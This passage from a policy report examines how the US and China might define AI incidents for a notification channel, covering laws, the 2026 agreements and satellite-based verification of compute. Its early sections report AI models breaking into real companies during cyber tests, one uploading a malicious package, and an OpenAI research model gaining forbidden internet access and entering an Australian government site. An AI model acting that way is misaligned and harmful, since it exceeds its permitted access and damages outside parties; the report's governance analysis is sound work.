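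These triggers are probably the easiest for rival states to accept. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangers that almost no government disputes.

### Models that broke into real companies

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and gave too little weight to signs that the targets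 were real. It finds no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

UK government testers reported a further case. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had done the same to three companies.

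Most of the definitions would not have required a report. California's SB 53 would not have, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and the models did not deceive their developer. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so some of these models may have fallen outside it anyway. In the EU, a report would have been due only if the damage was serious or if, for example, a model had read personal data in breach of EU law. The events fit the OECD's definition of a hazard, and those in which a company suffered a loss fit its definition of an incident. None of them seems to have needed the urgent large-scale response in Karson and Koh's definition, although a malicious package can spread quickly if many programmers install it.

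The flowchart does better because its near-miss question would produce an alert. The loss-of-control trigger would probably not apply, since the developers could stop their tests, but the same failure could happen at any company that tests models for hacking, and it did happen at three. An alert after the first Claude case would have given laboratories elsewhere, including in China, reason to check whether their own test environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic's public disclosure partly served this purpose without a treaty.

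A foreign government would have a stronger reason to want a notice if the victim were on its territory. Suppose a bank in Shanghai found an intruder and traced it to servers rented by an American AI company. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an intelligence operation, and the company's later statement that a test had gone wrong would sound like a cover story. A notice from the US government would be more believable if it arrived before the bank found the intruder, because governments do not usually disclose their own intelligence operations to the target.

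That suggests a simple trigger that none of the definitions contains: a model under a developer's control has entered a computer system in another country without permission. The event has a date, the victim can check the notice against its own logs, and the amount of damage does not matter. About nine cases from these months are publicly known, and only those that crossed a border would count. Governments would have to exclude their own intelligence agencies, which would make the rule easier to abuse, since a state could pass off a deliberate intrusion as a test, though not often without the other side noticing.

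### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

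OpenAI evidently considered the event serious, since it halted its most valuable work for 11 days, yet the event falls outside nearly every definition. It caused no reported injury, so SB 53 would apply only if the model had gained its access by deceiving OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. Ortega's proposal covers publicly deployed systems, and this was a research model, although Ortega notes that companies could in principle write security cases for internal use too. The event does not fit the EU's list of harms either.

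The OpenAI incident might have met the loss-of-control trigger, for which Gomez and colleagues ask whether the developer lacks a *confirmed* ability to intervene. If OpenAI could cut the connection as soon as it noticed, it had that ability. If for some hours it did not know what the model had reached or whether copies of anything had left its network, it lacked a confirmed ability to intervene, at least until it had checked. Requiring confirmation puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible because the developer has the logs.

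It would be better to tie the notice to the cause of a pause in training, such as a model gaining access to a network that its developer had closed to it, than to the pause itself. A pause would be a convenient trigger because it has exact dates and the company has already decided that the matter is serious, so no outsider needs to judge. But a company that knows stopping will lead to a message to Beijing has a reason not to stop. A rival would also learn that the leading company's training had stalled, which it might treat as a chance to catch up. A notice tied to the cause would be due whether or not the company paused, and it could leave the pause out.

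### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. With so many failures in one week, people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

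AI models have found a great many software flaws, and organisations rushing to repair them sometimes break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed this kind of repair work for the NSA's outage. The OECD's definition includes disruption that the use of an AI system causes only indirectly, so someone could call the outage an AI incident even though the AI worked as intended. Karson and Koh's definition excludes it, because no AI system malfunctioned, misbehaved or fell into the wrong hands. The narrower definition is better for notices between states, because the broader one would cover too many software repairs.

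The outages were not AI incidents, but a notice might still have been useful. A foreign government could have feared that an American model was out of control, and China might also have worried that Washington would blame Chinese hackers and retaliate. A short message could have addressed both fears by saying that investigators had found no sign of an AI malfunction or an attack and would report any change.

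If the state that suffered the damage told a rival "we do not think you did this," the message would be more credible than a denial from a suspect, because the state would be giving up a grievance it could have used. The forum post *the first 72 hours after a frontier ai incident* makes the related proposal that, if a foreign link seems plausible, officials should use an agreed technical channel before they blame anyone in public.

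However, *requiring* governments to send these messages would be a mistake. Networks fail all the time, and nobody could say which failures needed a denial. Once a government had sent several, its silence after the next outage would look like an admission. Investigators also rarely know the cause in the first hours, and one confident denial that turned out to be wrong would make later ones less credible. In the flowchart, an incident with an unclear cause stays in the process, and officials record how confident they are. A notice could likewise state low, medium or high confidence.

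The health rules, which let WHO ask a country about a rumour, offer a better model. If Beijing and Washington could ask each other whether AI had played a part in an outage, they would ask only when they were worried. A failure to answer would also be informative. The affected government could volunteer a denial whenever it thought one would help.

### Near misses

A near miss shows that a safeguard is weak before anyone is harmed. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason, and keep accident investigation separate from questions of blame. Ortega argues that nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology all count near misses or early warning signs as incidents and have clear criteria for them, and that AI should too.

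Binding AI laws mostly do not require companies to report near misses or warning signs. The EU's duty to report begins with a serious incident, although the Code of Practice brings near misses into companies' own risk assessments. SB 53 includes one warning sign, a model that deceives its developer. New York came closer to requiring such reports in an earlier version of its bill. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes a "safety incident" in that version as including events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, as well as the harm itself.

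The exposed Moltbook database is an example of what harm-based rules miss. Researchers from the security firm Wiz accessed it in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, some of which controlled AI agents with financial permissions. They reported the fault and the owner fixed it within hours. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at two or three on their five-level scale, but thought it could have reached four or five if criminals had found the database first.

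The objection to requiring notice of near misses is that there would be too many notices, because companies constantly block dangerous requests and each blocked request is a harm averted. Gomez and colleagues admit that they have not settled where a near miss begins, but they usefully distinguish harm that a working control prevented from harm that chance prevented. The first case shows that the safeguards work and needs no notice. Moltbook is an example of the second, as are the break-ins, in which the isolation of the test environment had already failed.

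Even with that filter, most near misses are not urgent. Governments could collect them as topics for the regular non-emergency exchanges that Karson and Koh want. An immediate alert is worth sending only when another country could act on it at once, for example because its companies run the same vulnerable software, or when that country may already have seen the event and misread it.

### Who decides that an incident has occurred

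The developer first decides whether an incident must be reported, and it has reasons to wait. A report can bring investigators, lawsuits and bad publicity, while a company that is still investigating does not yet have to report. How soon incidents are reported therefore depends heavily on how certain the developer must be before the reporting deadline starts.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed following California's rule, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as giving companies 15 days to report and requiring a report only when an incident had definitely happened. Legislators shortened the deadline to 72 hours and extended the duty to companies that reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Reasonable belief is also the better standard for notices between countries. It will cause some false alarms, but California and New York both let developers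 amend their reports, and a false alarm that is later corrected does less damage than a late notice.

Developers also set their own thresholds for what to report. Before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI closed an account for violent activity but did not alert the police because the chats did not meet its internal test of a credible and imminent risk. The company may have applied its test honestly, but people outside it had no way to know about the decision and question it.

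Next, the home government has to decide whether to notify other countries, and existing laws do not require it to. California's emergency office may send incident reports to the federal government after weighing trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but it does not have to. New York's office has similar discretion. If a developer in San Francisco discovered an incident on 1 March, it could lawfully report it to the state on 16 March. The state could then take weeks to pass the report on, or never do so, and the federal government would consider telling other countries only after receiving it. A treaty with a 24-hour deadline would mean little unless the deadline ran from the developer's discovery of the incident, or federal law required developers to report directly to the office that sends the notices.

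*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its system of national emergencies. A Chinese national standards committee also issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. Chinese officials would therefore probably judge an incident as an emergency to manage, whereas American officials would be working from a company's legal report. The two could easily disagree about whether an event was an incident at all. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose that the two governments agree on shared definitions and review incidents together afterwards. In those reviews, each side could ask why it had not received a notice.

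Others can also raise the question earlier. Victims find intruders on their networks, security researchers find exposed databases, and government testers see models misbehave, as British testers did with Claude. Gomez and Machado add that some campaigns leave no trace in any developer's systems and come to light only through intelligence services or journalists. A treaty could let a government that learns of an incident from any of these sources ask the home government for an explanation by a set deadline. The developer and its government would still make the first decision, but they would know that another government might ask about it.

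## The incident alerts that governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Neither commitment yet makes clear when a message is due.

### What Washington and Beijing have announced

The US and Chinese governments last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and saw the talks mainly as a way to manage the technology's risks. Chinese officials seemed to value them more for steadying the overall relationship, as climate talks once did. No second round followed, but when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President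 Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them.

The new talks began in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents to China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

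Both governments announced the channel a few days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, in almost identical wording. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the subject "super intelligence" (SI), the term Trump prefers to AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "AI" and includes the channel in the seventh of its eight items.

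| Date | Who | On the dialogue | On the incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent | Raised AI in the trade talks | Proposed it, for incidents that threaten national security |
| 20 September | Chinese state news agency | The teams discussed AI-related issues | Nothing |
| 24 September | China's commerce ministry | First AI dialogue within the trade consultations | Nothing |
| 25 September | White House | Next exchange by November | The two countries agreed to establish it |
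| 26 September | China's foreign ministry | Next exchange in November | The two countries agreed to establish it |
| 26 September | Wang Yi, China's foreign minister | Make good use of the dialogue mechanisms | Nothing |
| November | Bessent | Exchange of testing practices, checks before release, human authority over important decisions | Being set up, for serious incidents with a country's own models |
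| 19 November | Chinese state news agency, on the Shenzhen meeting | Strengthen communication on AI safety risks | Nothing |

Of these Chinese statements, only the foreign ministry's list mentions the channel. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has a single sentence on the New York talks on AI, and the commerce ministry's remarks, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), are hardly longer. Beijing may be less keen on the channel than Washington, which proposed it. But the omissions may also mean very little, because these are short press summaries and Wang's "mechanisms" may include the channel. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang also described an agreement to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and said the two countries should use their strengths instead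 of guarding against each other.

The channel was under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). By 17 November the two governments had not announced a date for the November exchange. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by Yang and Wang (2026), reports that Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Neither account mentions the channel, but the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which might cover it.

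American officials described more agreement at Shenzhen than the written accounts contain. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement contained this. There is no public sign yet that the channel has opened. It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place, unless the leaders' own meeting counts.

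### The missing trigger

Neither the White House's September fact sheet nor China's September version defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, immediately noticed the omission in the fact sheet. Bessent came closest to describing what would trigger an alert when he spoke of threats to national security in September and of a serious incident involving a government's own models in November.

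The two descriptions cover different events. Suppose criminals in Ohio use a Chinese open-weight model to shut down several American hospitals. The attack could threaten US national security, so the US might send an alert under the September description. Under the November one, the US would have nothing to report because the model is not American. China would have something to report, but it might not know about the attack.

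An alert channel between two countries can also leave out the country that an incident affects. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Bessent's November wording does not require that the other country be affected. Because the model was American, Washington would have had to tell Beijing if the incident was serious enough, even though Beijing had no need to know. Australia needed to know but is not part of the channel.

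The two names could also cause disputes. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American and Chinese texts probably mean the same thing. But an American official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could read SI as covering only the most advanced models, and a Chinese official could object that the agreement was about AI.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack even after receiving a message about it. If Washington sends an alert about a runaway model, Chinese officials also need to know whether Washington is asking for help, warning them to disconnect certain systems, or only informing them.

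### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

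Without a deadline, a company that reported a stolen model after six months could still claim to have kept its promise. The EU's rules already set firmer deadlines for the incidents they cover.

The governments of the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta, but some other leading American developers did. These companies learn of incidents first, so if they share alerts directly, France and Canada could hear about an incident in San Francisco without waiting for the US government to pass it on. The Chinese government would not have this route, and a company might hesitate to use it if the US government regarded the details as sensitive.

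### Proposals for the US-China channel

Karson and Koh want a voluntary channel between civilian officials that carries only technical information about incidents. They would limit it to the United States and China, partly because the two lead in frontier AI and partly because each extra member would make coordination harder and bring its own political aims. The channel's scope would include accidents whose effects unintentionally cross a border. Neither side would accept an enforceable commitment, and the channel should give neither an advantage over the other.

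The same institute's later report, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents. It draws lessons from the talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, in which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit from attending. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, though, because they were suspended when relations were at their worst. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

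MacCarthy and Schonander want their proposed exchanges between experts to involve no bargaining. Talks on export controls or joint regulation would continue separately. Red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, similarly thinks cooperation could start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder it. Some Chinese scholars also favour a narrow approach, with joint or parallel exercises, a common vocabulary and a way to communicate about incidents.

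The scientists behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety want governments to agree on red lines. A red line can also serve as a trigger, since an official can ask whether a model has crossed it. The proposal has little chance with the present US administration. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump was still rejecting global AI regulation in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

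The announced plans most resemble the proposals that involve no commitments. The two governments intend to exchange testing practices, as MacCarthy and Schonander suggest, and to open a channel like the one Karson and Koh describe. A joint definition of an incident would fit this approach. It would list which events the governments will tell each other about without regulating anyone, so Kratsios's objection would not apply.

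Another choice is which officials should run the channel. The 2026 talks have taken place alongside trade negotiations, with the Treasury leading the American side, whereas security officials and diplomats led in 2024. Trade officials meet often and already had a working relationship, but their talks also break down over matters unrelated to AI. At the September summit the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the channel's staff also negotiate tariffs, it could stop operating whenever the truce lapses. However, the foreign ministry's list puts AI and trade in separate items, so the governments may intend to separate the two.

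### What silence would mean

The alert channel was easier to start because the governments didn't define which events require an alert. A definition would have forced each government to decide which embarrassing events it would disclose to a rival, and the talks in New York took place only five days before the announcement. A channel with no definition is also better than two more years without talks. But without a definition, a government that receives no alert can't tell whether nothing happened or the other side decided the event didn't need reporting.

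Suppose a large American network fails and officials in Beijing think there is a 10% chance that an AI system out of control caused it. They receive no alert. How much this should reassure them depends on how often Washington would send one if their fear were correct. If *p* is the chance they gave it beforehand and *s* is the share of real incidents that Washington reports, then

chance after silence = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

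This assumes that Washington never sends an alert about an incident that did not happen. With *p* at 10%, the results are:

| Share of real incidents reported | Chance of an AI incident, given silence |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

If Washington reports nine in ten of its incidents, hearing nothing from it removes most of Beijing's worry that one has happened, but if it reports one in five, that worry falls only slightly.

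Under the voluntary design, Beijing would not know which row it was in and could not easily find out. Companies and journalists often reveal incidents months later. If there were an agreed trigger, Chinese officials could check each incident against the alerts they had received. Without one, Washington could always reply that the event had not been serious enough, and might sincerely believe that.

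The alerts that do arrive would still be useful. A warning that someone has stolen a dangerous model is worth having even from a government that chooses when to send one. The voluntary design can therefore warn others about dangers fairly well, though it may do a poor job of reassuring them.

A voluntary channel could also fall out of use if one side sends far more than the other. American companies have disclosed many incidents in 2026, and several US laws require reports, so Washington would probably have more to send. If only the United States sent alerts for a year, some in Congress would ask why it was telling China about its failures and getting nothing back. Russia stopped sending notices under the Hague Code partly because the United States was not sending any. Karson and Koh's rule that neither side should gain an advantage doesn't solve this, because the imbalance would come from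 how much each government knows and chooses to tell.

Vague agreements between these two countries can also stay vague, as their 2014 memorandum on military activities has. If the governments want the AI channel to develop further, they could set a deadline in the action plan for experts to propose a first short list of triggers. Until then, they could at least exchange weekly test messages so that neither side has to wonder whether silence means the equipment has failed.

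### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had direct lines for emergencies since 1998, when they agreed to set one up between their presidents. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three people. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for several days. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. American officials again could not get their Chinese counterparts to answer in the first hours. China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

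The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008, but a call on it has a lead time of 48 hours. That suits a planned conversation between ministers but is far too slow for an AI incident. If a model under test uploaded a malicious software package at noon on Monday, the ministers would not speak until noon on Wednesday, when programmers in both countries would have been installing it for two days. The US and Russia give 24 hours' notice of missile launches, even though those notices require no response.

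This record is stronger evidence against telephone calls than against written alerts. In 1999, in 2001 and during the 2023 balloon incident, American officials wanted a conversation, and Chinese officials probably did not want one before their leaders had settled on a position. A written alert needs only a duty officer to receive it, and Beijing could learn from it without replying.

The same habit could also delay the sending of alerts. If Chinese officials needed time to agree on what to say about a collision that both sides knew had happened, they would need at least as long for an AI failure with an unknown cause that Washington had not noticed. American officials would have similar trouble, because the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and a company's lawyers would all want to see the text. The remedy is to settle the form of the first message in advance. It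 might contain only the time, the kind of system and the country affected, and a duty officer could send it without asking a minister. Explanations and apologies could follow once the politicians had agreed on them.

China's foreign ministry also announced in September that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The countries could therefore end up with a military channel and a civilian one. Karson and Koh's exclusion of hostile acts by states would then be hard to apply whenever nobody knew who was behind an intrusion. Officials might delay an alert while they argued about which channel to use, or send it through one channel while their counterparts were watching the other. It would be simpler to send every first alert through the civilian channel and move the matter to the military one only if evidence of a state's involvement emerges.

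## Checking notices against what outsiders can observe

A government that receives a notice from a rival, or that expected one and heard nothing, will look for its own evidence. Outsiders can judge fairly well whether the other country has enough computing capacity for a large training run. They can tell much less about whether a run is under way, and they usually learn what the resulting model can do only when the developer releases it.

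### Does the capacity exist?

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures large AI sites. Its analysts learn of a site from news reports or company announcements, then buy satellite pictures and look up permits. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits outdoors. The analysts count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that, roughly how much power its computers can draw.

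The method can be very accurate, but it has also produced large errors. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, its first estimate for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can also hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside to count.

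These errors are large enough to affect rankings. In September 2026 the largest operating AI site that Epoch AI tracked was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at an estimated 946 megawatts. By 6 November, Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If each estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, New Carlisle could have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts and Colossus 2 from 680 to 1,320, so the order could easily be wrong.

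How data centers rank by size hardly matters for notification. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's capacity equals 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If they all worked on one training run at 40% of peak speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. If the capacity estimate were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the run would take about four weeks or seven, and the site would still be large enough to matter for notification.

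Sites that nobody has found are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, but nobody outside them knows how much more.

Pictures are also useful for checking developers' declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of two sites. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. A picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steelwork seemed nearly but not fully complete, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". At the first Colossus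 site, in Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines.

The evidence visible from outside is much worse for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten work out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) what a site of each size looks like from outside when nobody is trying to hide it.

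| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Power | Data centres above this power worldwide | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cooling plant too large for an ordinary building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between the other two figures | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Nothing distinctive, since the site fits in a 12-metre container |

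The 10-megawatt limit is based on one open-source study, in which a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could not confidently rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though a 100,000-chip site would be difficult to hide.

Power connections help confirm a site's size. In Memphis, the local utility published a map showing the capacities of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation was about the same size as the larger one, so it probably had a capacity of 150 megawatts too, which matched what the utility later announced. Utility records are less useful for finding AI sites, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also be an aluminium smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified.

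Chip sales are harder to disguise, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, each able to reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Ten is an upper limit, since the missing chips are probably spread among many owners.

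A sales record shows who bought the chips, but not necessarily where they are or who uses them. Even at a well-studied site, analysts can revise their estimates of which chips are there. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the newer Huawei chips at Horinger from 118,000 to about 105,000 and added some older ones, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

Spending shows that a company is building capacity, but rarely that it is training a model. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, and investors can see sums that large in the accounts of listed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Renting enough chips for 10^26 FLOP costs around $140 million, less than half a percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, and could easily go unnoticed in a large company's research budget.

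Unlisted companies publish much less. In *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is preparing a large chip order for a site of about one gigawatt. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the report.

Hiring is even weaker evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, two of which include monitoring where AI researchers work. A company that suddenly recruits people who have managed very large training runs probably wants to do one, but the recruits may join a year before it starts, so hiring cannot confirm the date in a notice.

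### Is a training run under way?

Satellite images can show that a data centre is operating. Epoch AI's analysts concluded that buildings at Horinger had started operating, based partly on coloured streaks that moving fan blades left in the images. They later saw water vapour over some cooling towers and cars outside another building. These signs would look the same whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

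Analysts may not even know who is using the chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Its entry for *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, a 221-megawatt campus in Inner Mongolia, describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". The operator, VNET, has said that the campus handles requests related to training, which is useful but self-reported.

Electricity use differs somewhat between training and serving customers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that training came within about 3% of the available power at its peaks, while serving models left about 21% spare. At a 1,000-megawatt site, that would mean peaks of about 970 megawatts for training and 790 for serving. But an outsider who estimated the site's capacity from its fans might put it anywhere between 710 and 1,400 megawatts,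 which is too imprecise to show the difference. The electricity company could measure the difference, though many sites do both kinds of work at once.

### How much one piece of evidence should change a belief

Suppose that officials in Washington think there is a 20% chance that China has started a large training run without the notice it promised. They then learn that a big Chinese data centre is drawing a lot of power. If there is an undeclared run, they would expect to see this with probability 0.9. If there is none, they would still expect it with probability 0.6, because serving customers also takes a lot of power. Their new belief should be

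0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 = 27%.

Suppose they instead find a large new site that China left out of its declarations. They think the probability of finding such a site is 0.9 if there is an undeclared run and 0.05 if there isn't. The same calculation gives an 82% probability of an undeclared run. The last column below shows the probability they should assign if they look for each sign and don't find it.

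| Evidence | Chance if there is an undeclared run | Chance if there is none | Belief if seen | Belief if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High power draw | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Large undeclared site | 0.9 | 0.05 | 82% | 3% |

Officials can learn little from high power draw but a good deal from low power draw, since a large run needs the power. Images of idle cooling towers could be quite reassuring if officials know about all the large sites.

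The new site is strong evidence of an undeclared run only because officials would rarely see one otherwise, which depends on China having declared its other sites. If it had declared nothing, officials would constantly find new data centres built for ordinary commercial reasons, and the 0.05 might become 0.5. Finding one would then raise the 20% only to 31%. If the two sides exchanged lists of their large data centres each year, without any mention of training, each side's satellite pictures would be much more informative.

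All these numbers are guesses, and the result also depends on the starting belief. An official who began at 5% would reach 49% after finding the undeclared site, and could reasonably disagree with a colleague who began at 20%. Even if they agreed that a run was taking place, they could disagree about whether it was large enough to need a notice, much as Western governments and Russia disagreed about which troops to count.

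Officials could also mistakenly count the same evidence several times. High power draw, spinning fans, water vapour, heat in infrared images and a full car park may all come from one busy data centre. If officials treated these as five independent signs, each as strong as the power reading, their belief would rise from 20% to 65%. Because the signs share a cause, the correct figure may be barely above the 27% that the power reading alone would justify.

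### What can the model do?

Foreign experts can test a model as soon as its developer releases it. If its weights are open, they can also count its parameters and see what it does without its safeguards. They can then check an earlier notice, for example by testing for a listed ability that a government had said the model lacked.

Testing a released model is a poor way to find out how its developer trained it. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less computation than outsiders thought, even though they had been able to use the models for months. A foreign government could therefore learn from a release that it had missed a strong model, but still be unable to prove that the training had crossed a compute threshold.

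Governments can also make a rough guess about unreleased models from past trends. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models have been about eight months behind the frontier, so it expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. An average like this is useful for planning, but it would not show that a laboratory had suddenly pulled ahead, which is when a missing notice would matter most.

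Before a model is released, outsiders learn about it mainly from people with inside knowledge. A leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, covered the company's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* assesses which of the claims are technically plausible. It also assesses a claim by another Chinese company, Meituan, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Insiders can be mistaken or exaggerate, so leaks often need to be checked against the same satellite and chip data used to check notices.

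Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to work and are suitable for checking many different claims. California's SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. A federal bill introduced in May 2025 would extend such protection to reports about AI security flaws and dangers to the public.

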